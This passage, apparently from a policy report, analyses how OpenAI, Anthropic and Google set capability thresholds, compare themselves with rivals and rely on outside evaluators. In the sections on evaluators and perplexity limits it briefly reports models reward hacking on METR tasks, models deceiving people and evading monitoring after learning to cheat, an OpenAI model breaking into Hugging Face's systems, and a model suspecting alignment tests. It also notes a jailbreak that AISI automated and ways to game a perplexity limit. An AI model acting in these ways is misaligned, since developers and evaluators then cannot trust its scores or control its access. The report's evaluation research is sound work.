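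ailabwatch criticised OpenAI for leaving such an allowance out of its framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, but a company that wants to rule out a capability needs an upper bound. Without a stated value for *g*, two committees could both promise to be cautious and make opposite decisions about the same 20%.

A developer that applies the safeguards for High as a precaution still has to decide whether the model has reached Critical, where caution is far more burdensome. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology because it reached none of the four indicator scores for that level. The company called those indicators preliminary and found such scores difficult to set. For three of the four, it had consulted a survey of 14 outside experts.

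Astra fell well short of some of these indicators, so the conclusion may be right. But OpenAI was less cautious here than at the High level, where it counted every refusal as a success and acted before the laboratory studies were complete. If it had declined to rule out Critical, it would also have had to consider whether to halt development. The incentive that Anthropic described is strongest here, because the more a finding would hurt a company, the more tempting it is to accept a weak test as proof that the model is safe.

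Precaution therefore makes evaluation settings less important when a developer has already built the safeguards and can keep them in place. Test quality still matters just as much when crossing a threshold would delay a model or stop its development.

### Can outsiders show that a developer broke its promise?

Critics of Anthropic's rewrite worry that nobody outside the company could prove a violation. If a developer promises safeguards at 50% and its model scores 55%, anyone can see whether it added them. But if it promises to weigh the evidence, it can answer any complaint by saying it weighed the evidence differently.

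However, fixed wording doesn't always make a violation provable. The halt rule was one of the plainest sentences in OpenAI's framework, but there are still arguments on both sides about whether Astra's development complied with it.

An earlier dispute involved GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law, watchdog claims* (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not kept its own safety commitments when it released the model. OpenAI had made the classification publicly, so the dispute was over what the classification required. For a High cyber model, OpenAI calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. But it describes the corresponding risk as arising "in conjunction with" a separate ability to act autonomously over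 long periods. ailabwatch had pointed out in 2025 that it was unclear whether a model needed both abilities before those safeguards became compulsory.

A promise tied to a fixed score can also be too easy to keep. The developer in the worked example could promise safeguards at a score of 50%, test its model once with the basic scaffold, and publish the resulting 20%. Outsiders would find no violation because the promise specified the score but not the settings.

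Under Anthropic's current policy, outsiders can check whether the company followed its procedures more easily than whether its conclusions are right. They can see whether a Risk Report appears within six months, and a late one would be a clear breach. A third party also reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. Outsiders can dispute the report's reasoning, which they could not do if Anthropic published only a score, but a bad argument would not be a clear breach if the chief executive found it convincing.

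The critics are therefore right that judgement makes a broken promise harder to prove, but a fixed test would help only if the developer also fixed its settings. The developer could state in advance the scaffold, the number of attempts and the results that would change its conclusion, and still leave its committee some discretion. For example, the committee might be free to treat a model as more dangerous than its score suggests, as OpenAI did with Astra despite Irregular's result, but be required to publish its reasons for treating a model as less dangerous. The developer in the example would then have to explain publicly why it discounted a score of 82%.

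## Commitments that depend on other developers' results

A developer can usually decide whether its model needs safeguards without knowing how rivals' models score, but all three frameworks contain clauses that make what it has to do depend on a rival's capabilities or safeguards. Most of these clauses concern *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. To apply them, a company has to compare its results with another company's, and a misleading comparison could lead it to drop a safeguard.

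### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

OpenAI allows for the possibility that another developer will build or release a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Attackers could then get dangerous help elsewhere, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that domain, on three conditions:

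- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Confirmation is easiest when the rival publishes its model's weights, as Reflection does. OpenAI could then test the model with its own scaffold, token limit and number of attempts, and could train away the refusals. If the rival only sells access to a monitored service, OpenAI would have to either test the model despite refusals and classifiers or rely on the rival's model report. Such reports are often too vague. For example, OpenAI couldn't compare Grok 4.20's virology score with its own indicator score without knowing the answer format.

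OpenAI also has to compare safeguards, and safeguard test results depend on settings too. Astra refused 91.5% of the trick requests in a set OpenAI chose. A rival could report 95% on an easier set and still have weaker protection. To show its safeguards are stronger, OpenAI would have to run the same attacks against both models, with the same number of tries.

Another part of the framework lets rivals' models influence a decision without the three conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence of how other companies protect their models. The group could therefore give some weight to a rival's release without OpenAI announcing that it had done so, as long as nobody regarded this as lowering the required safeguards.

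The clause also adds a second baseline. OpenAI decides whether a model counts as High for biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release can't change that classification, but it can affect which safeguards a High model gets, because OpenAI may compare the model with whatever else is available today when choosing them.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research.

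| Scenario | What Anthropic has to establish | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic in the lead* | It has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| *Competitors have strong safety measures* | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can. |
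| *General upleveling* | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. |

Published results give little support for the first comparison, because model reports mostly describe models that a company has released or is about to release. Anthropic would need to know what its competitors will have in several months, and even perfectly comparable scores would not show that.

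The second scenario requires evidence about *every* relevant competitor. Suppose there are four, all of them careful, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong enough evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it has only a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of getting that evidence for all four. A vague model report from one company could keep the promise from applying.

The third comparison is the most practical, because Anthropic would only have to look at one safeguard at one competitor. Anthropic would still need to know how well the safeguard works and what it costs. A company might describe a new classifier in detail but publish nothing about how often attackers get past it.

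If a competitor is about as capable as Anthropic and has weak or unknown safeguards, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic can therefore be freed from a duty to delay because information is missing, whichever company failed to publish it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in, and says it will use its best judgement. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios don't cover.

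Anthropic has a separate duty to compare when it argues from marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its Risk Report has to cover four subjects:

- how its present and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk;
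- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing further;
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Readers could then see the total risk and Anthropic's share of it. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to test its own and competitors' models under the same settings, so Anthropic could meet this commitment by comparing published scores.

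### Google's allowance for similar models

Google has the loosest wording of the three. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse from a public release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It would have to establish that the other models are similar, which requires testing them under common settings, or at least knowing the settings behind both sides' results.

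Google also makes an allowance in its security against theft. It recommends a security level for each threshold, but may accept a lower one if its protection matches or exceeds what other companies give to models with similar capabilities or risks. This comparison would be hard to make from public documents, because companies have good reason not to publish security details that a thief could use. Google's standard is also slightly weaker than OpenAI's, because Google may match a rival where OpenAI has to do better.

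Neither allowance requires a developer to announce its use. Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards as a consideration in releasing models past its AI research thresholds, though the security allowance still applies to those models.

### A wrong conclusion about who is ahead

Suppose developers A and B each have a model past the threshold for hacking. A tested its model with a plain scaffold and one attempt per task, and it scored 40%. A compares this with a 60% score for B's model, which was obtained with a scaffold tuned to that model and four attempts per task. A's managers conclude that B's model is more capable. B also has weak safeguards, so they decide that attackers would gain little if A released its model with lighter filters than planned.

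The full set of results would have shown them the opposite:

| Model | Plain scaffold, one attempt | Tuned scaffold, four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 40% | 75% |
| B's | 25% | 60% |

A's model scores 15 points higher than B's when both are tested with the same settings, whichever of the two sets is used. But A compared the weak result for its own model with the strong result for B's, so its model appeared to be 20 points behind. An attacker who could previously get a model that scores 60% can now get one that scores 75%, so the release adds the risk that A thought it was avoiding. If A had promised to delay whenever it was in the lead, as Anthropic has, the same mistake would have kept it from realizing that it had to delay.

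A's error came from the weak test of its own model. Let *a* and *b* be the measured scores of the two models, and let *g* be the most that better elicitation could add to *a*. A can conclude that B's model is at least as capable only if

*b* ≥ *a* + *g*.

Here *b* is 60 and *a* is 40, so the conclusion holds if *g* is at most 20 points, but the true value of *g* is at least 35. To prove that it was *ahead*, A would instead have to estimate the allowance for B's model, which is harder because A can't see how well B's staff tested it.

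The risk that B's model already poses also depends on what customers can get from it despite its safeguards, which could be much less than 60% would suggest. A therefore needs the strongest result for its own model with the planned lighter filters, and a realistic result for B's model as sold.

Developers normally gain from making their own model look stronger, as Google did when it compared a Gemini score obtained with 32 chains of reasoning to a GPT-4 score obtained with five examples. Under a marginal-risk clause, however, they gain from making their model look weaker. A product-launch chart may therefore be safer evidence for a marginal-risk argument than a comparison the company makes specifically to support that argument.

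### The case for these clauses and the fear of a race

Anthropic defends its approach as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Google similarly thinks that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

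Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers each have a 1% chance of success using a badly protected model from developer B. The expected number of successful attacks is ten. Developer A can't reduce that number even by guarding its own model perfectly, because the attackers will use B's. If A relaxes its safeguards and its model is no more useful to attackers than B's, the number stays at about ten. But if A relaxes them and its model gives each attacker a 1.5% chance, the number rises to 15. The case for relaxing safeguards because B's are weak therefore depends on how the two models compare, and A could easily get that comparison wrong.

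Even an equally capable model can add some risk. B may ban suspicious users, who could then turn to A, and an attacker stuck on a problem could try both models. B might also improve its safeguards next month, and attackers could then use A's model for help they can no longer get from B's.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival should limit the race to the bottom that people usually fear, in which each developer cites the others' low standards as a reason to lower its own. If the rival's safeguards rate 50 on some scale, OpenAI's can't go below 50. Two companies with this rule can't both use it to undercut each other if they measure safeguards correctly.

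The companies may not measure each other's safeguards correctly. Suppose the true rating of both A's and B's safeguards is 80, but each company underrates the other's by ten points because it attacks a rival's model harder than its own. A measures B's safeguards at 70 and lowers its own to 71. B then measures A's at 61 and lowers its own to 62. A measures B's at 52 and lowers its own to 53. At each step, both companies believe they are the more careful one. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, should prevent this decline, but its staff would assess that risk using the same faulty comparison.

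Anthropic's promise of general upleveling works in the opposite direction, since a better safeguard at one company gives another a reason to improve its own. It is the weakest of the three promises because it doesn't commit Anthropic to any delay.

The clauses also differ in whether outsiders would know that a developer had used them. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, and Anthropic would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, but Google could take rivals' models into account without disclosing it. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful developer pauses and others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Astra, the hardest public test of OpenAI's framework to date, isn't an example of OpenAI using its clause either, because OpenAI justified that release by saying its safeguards were sufficient.

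### A common limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's record of how well successive models predict text, measured by perplexity, and argued that companies should compare themselves on this basis. He also proposed "common limits" that would use perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

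Eight days later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan as a series of steps, each requiring safeguards first. Altman had already welcomed Pachocki's proposal, calling the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoping that the field could agree on common limits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

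*Perplexity* comes from the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Suppose the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*. Its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its perplexity is e^*L*. The unit of loss is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

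Perplexity avoids many of the problems with dangerous-capability tests. Researchers can compute it on the raw model, before refusal training, and it needs no scaffold, tools or repeated attempts. It also doesn't saturate the way a 300-question test does, although no one knows how low the loss can go. But it still depends on two settings: the text and the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts the text into tokens.

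Take two models tested on the same text:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token | 2.0 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Average length of a token | 4 bytes | 3 bytes |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Loss in bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Y has lower perplexity than X but is the worse predictor. Its tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to predict, but there are more of them. On a million bytes of text, X makes 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 500,000 nats, while Y makes about 333,000 with a total loss of about 533,000 nats. Dividing the loss per token by bytes per token, and by ln 2 to convert nats to bits, gives the fairer figure in the last row.

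In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on perplexity per token that didn't adjust for this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard.

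They are right about the arithmetic, but a limit has to include the adjustment explicitly. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity, or average loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If a limit of 0.68 applied to loss per token, a developer whose model had a loss of 0.67 could make its tokens 5% longer and report about 0.70 with no change in how well the model predicts text.

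Even OpenAI's own curve may have this kind of problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it doesn't correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

The choice of text is harder to correct for than the tokenizer. Computer code and legal boilerplate are easier to predict than poetry, and a model does better on passages it saw in training. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover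 (2026) say they think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for all the companies. If so, perplexity would be considerably easier to standardise than a hacking test.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds to a model and a cap on it would push companies towards more of that training.

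The evidence for the first objection is strong. Anthropic compared OpenAI's models on loss and on its own index of overall capability. The Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

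o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so leaves the loss unchanged. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, the index rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

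Pretraining has since become important again. Mowshowitz finds a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and another from GPT-6.2 to an internal OpenAI model. A limit on loss would therefore slow a source of progress in late 2026, even though it would not have affected most of the progress of the preceding years.

Larsen and colleagues raise the problem of gaming, which is unusual here because a developer near the limit wants a *bad* score. In their extreme example, a very capable model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity on normal text infinite even though it could manage without that letter. An auditor would catch that, but subtler tricks, such as an odd tokenizer or training data that makes predictions worse, might be hard to tell apart from legitimate research choices. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and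 perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden, which means a perplexity limit would need elicitation too.

Kaplan also objects that companies unable to improve pretraining under a limit would have more reason to expand reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The column cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train and then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

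Some of these objections are to using perplexity alone, which Pachocki hadn't proposed. According to Larsen and colleagues, he had already listed four difficulties: comparison between companies, the gap between perplexity and any test a developer could act on, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor. Larsen and colleagues share the worry about unused research building up, and think post-training alone might already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour a limit because it would gain time and could become the start of a broader standard, but they think other ways of slowing development are better.

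According to the column, Kaplan also wants more than one measure, including a model's overall capability after training and its tendency to evade monitoring. These measures would correct the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3, but testers would again have to choose a prompt, a scaffold, a token limit and a number of attempts. Perplexity also could not replace the thresholds for weapons and hacking, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how much they can help an attacker.

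## Common testing conditions set by outside evaluators and law

A developer that compares its model with a rival's has an interest in the result and can't see how thoroughly the rival tested. An outside evaluator could test both models itself, or a law could require both companies to test in the same way, though someone would first have to define what that means.

### Equal settings or equal effort

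Under *equal settings*, the tester gives every model the same prompt, scaffold, tools and token budget. Under *equal effort*, the tester works equally hard to get the best performance from each model, which usually leads to a different prompt and scaffold for each.

Giving models the same test under the same conditions works well for ranking them, because if one does clearly better, the tester can attribute the difference to the models. When the goal is to rule out danger, it makes more sense to put equal effort into finding the best setup for each model, because an attacker will use whatever scaffold works best with the model at hand.

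A common scaffold can understate the capabilities of a model that its developer trained to work differently. Suppose a company trains model Q to keep its plans in a file, and the common scaffold doesn't provide files. Q scores 40%, but would have scored 65% with a file to write in. If the indicator score is 50%, Q won't trigger safeguards under the common test, though it should. The test may also rank Q too low against models that don't need files.

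OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks when the scaffold used compaction. A common scaffold without compaction would therefore have under-elicited it. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the tester is making a claim about capability. It advises evaluators to say whether they are testing a claim about what a model can do at its strongest, how it compares with others, or how well its safeguards hold.

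Equal effort is harder to define than equal settings. A tester might spend 40 hours tuning a scaffold for each of two models, but if she has worked with one model for a year and the other for a week, equal hours won't produce equally good scaffolds. Effort is also harder for outsiders to check than a token limit.

As a compromise, OpenAI suggests comparing models by choosing a fixed set of scaffolds in advance and running every model through them. A tester could then keep each model's best result. In the example, Q would get its 65% as long as one scaffold in the set had files. This costs several times as much as a single run and still misses any scaffold outside the set, but OpenAI considers a custom scaffold for every model and task impractical.

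OpenAI also names its own open-source coding software, Codex, as a possible common scaffold. Codex is convenient, but it may favor OpenAI's models because OpenAI builds both. That objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's request that evaluators use Codex as at least a baseline when testing OpenAI's own models.

A protocol that ranks models well may still be a poor measure of whether any of them is dangerous. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 commercial models the same chemical and biological tests and used an AI model to judge the answers. The judge ranked the answers much as three human experts did, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance to misuse and 0.63 for harmfulness. But on a 100-point scale, its scores were higher than the experts' by 24 points for resistance to misuse and 18 for harmfulness, so the paper uses the judge only for ranking. An error that affects every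 model equally does not change their order, but it could put all 12 on the wrong side of an indicator score.

### What outside evaluators hold constant

Five evaluators that test models from several developers, or several models from one, each fix different conditions:

| Evaluator | What stays the same | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | The same snapshot of 226 hacking challenges for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular's published account gives no scaffold or token budget |
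| AISI | The same simulated networks | The networks have no active defenders |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | One ReAct scaffold and fixed token budgets for agent tests | A larger budget or another scaffold might raise scores |
| METR | Tasks, scoring and a small set of scaffolds within each batch of results | A model's best scaffold may lie outside the set |
| Gray Swan | Private benchmarks written by its own researchers, with attacks drawn from public competitions | Most of the tests measure safeguards and behaviour, not capability |

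Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups the challenges by predicted difficulty. The challenges use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Because both models faced the same challenges, the jump is good evidence that Astra is the better hacker. The difficulty labels are less reliable, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The labels don't describe what is hard for a model, so zero on the elite challenges is less reassuring than it sounds. Readers also can't tell whether Irregular gave both models the same settings or tuned a scaffold for each.

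The target's settings also differ between tests. Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's own experts tested Astra against a browser with the sandbox on, so the two browser results describe different achievements.

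AISI's networks allow comparisons between companies. In "The Last Ones", an agent starts with no passwords and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That gap is too small to rank them, because if the two were equally good, chance alone would give Mythos six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6% on AISI's hardest individual tasks, again within the margin of error. Both were clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

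The Mythos result came from a newer snapshot than the one AISI had tested before. The newer snapshot also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. So even an evaluator with fixed tests can underestimate a model by testing an early snapshot. AISI points out that the networks also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so attacks on them tend to be easier than on a well-defended network.

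METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows why common scoring matters as much as common settings. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes were *reward hacking*, meaning the model had exploited a shortcut in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI cites this case in its playbook as a reason to review individual runs. A developer that used METR's tasks and scaffolds but skipped the review could report a figure about twice as high.

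Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more models than any of the others, with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Its two weapons benchmarks measure how often jailbreak attempts succeed. On the biological weapons benchmark, 2.9% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Customers can reasonably conclude that Astra's safeguards are harder to break than Neon's. But capability thresholds concern how much a model would help someone who had broken its safeguards, and these tests don't measure that.

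Testing only a single attempt also makes both models look safer than they are. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 77% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards and a 96% chance of getting past Neon's. AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards more like a determined attacker would. They found one jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, and used Codex to build a scaffold that applied it automatically from one message to the next. This kind of test is better evidence of whether safeguards are adequate, but an evaluator couldn't easily repeat it in the same way for 54 models, the number in Gray Swan's weapons benchmarks.

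### When an outside result contradicts the developer

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI combines its results with a method from educational testing called *item response theory*. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model *i* has capability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

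*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

Software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Some of the underlying scores show where the disagreement comes from:

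| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, restricted set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
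| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek roughly matches Opus in the first three rows and trails by 14 to 17 points in the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's own report. Both parties could be reporting every score truthfully, since they disagreed mainly because they chose different tests.

CAISI's settings are a less likely explanation. Its staff used the temperature, context length and thinking level that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That check can't rule out a poor scaffold, because the benchmark's science questions don't require a scaffold. But DeepSeek was only five points behind Opus on SWE-Bench Verified, which CAISI ran with the same ReAct agent as the hacking and translation tests and half their token budget. DeepSeek also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, for which CAISI lists no agent budget.

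CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. PortBench is unpublished, so its tasks are unlikely to have been in any model's training data. DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's could differ partly because some models were trained on public tests.

The same thing happened that summer with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

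In this second assessment, CAISI moved some way from equal settings towards equal effort. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. When it tested the American models' capabilities, it switched off the outer safeguards but not the refusals trained into the models. Those refusals could have lowered the American scores on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate CAISI test of 10 such tasks.

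CAISI's results are hard to combine with developers' own. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. The problem sets also differ. CAISI used 489 problems, while OpenAI had used 477 and averaged four runs, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3 and seems to have used the whole set. CAISI's scores are therefore useful for comparing the models it tested, but not for checking whether a developer's published number is right.

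In both cases the developer's figures made its model look more capable than the outside evaluator's did. Understating capability is the more serious error for capability thresholds. To catch it, an outside evaluator has to test harder than the developer did, and a small fixed budget makes that harder. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per task on its hacking test. The weighting prevents an exact comparison with AISI's budgets, but scores on AISI's networks were still rising at 100 million tokens.

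### What outsiders don't get to see

CAISI could test DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because their weights were public. Evaluators of closed models depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their tests less rigorous.

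An evaluator with one week has to choose between running many tests with a simple scaffold and running a few with a good one. Neither is enough to rule out a capability across a whole domain. If the evaluator can test only the version released to customers, it may also be unable to tell whether the model is refusing to answer or lacks the knowledge to answer. The developer avoids both problems in its own tests, so its results may be better evidence of what the model can do, even though it has more reason to want a low score.

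Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before launch is too late to catch risks that arise inside the company. For example, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems long before any such test would have taken place. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

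Access to a model's reasoning matters because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. When Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control runs. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed these signs. In an earlier post, Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings for the same reason.

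Companies have started to widen access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but considers the terms a retreat from Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

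These first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. As described, they wouldn't check whether OpenAI allowed enough attempts in its biology tests or set its indicator scores correctly. A smaller project might be more useful for capability thresholds. An evaluator could take the tests on which a model fell just short and try to raise the score.

Evaluators may also be reluctant to upset the companies they depend on. In September more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises gaps in the Forum's more detailed standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard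 can't prevent a company from rewarding friendly evaluators with future access. That last pressure is hard to remove through payment rules and would persist as long as developers choose who tests them.

Government bodies don't depend on developers for business, but they answer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

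Developers describe outside evaluations as an addition to their own. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside evaluations can confirm internal results, contribute independent methods and supply missing expertise, "where appropriate". None of these purposes requires a company to act on an evaluator's findings.

Public records suggest that companies often don't respond to outside evaluators' findings, or don't say so when they do. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of their 1,120 findings, 211 pointed to a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented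 and linked to the finding.

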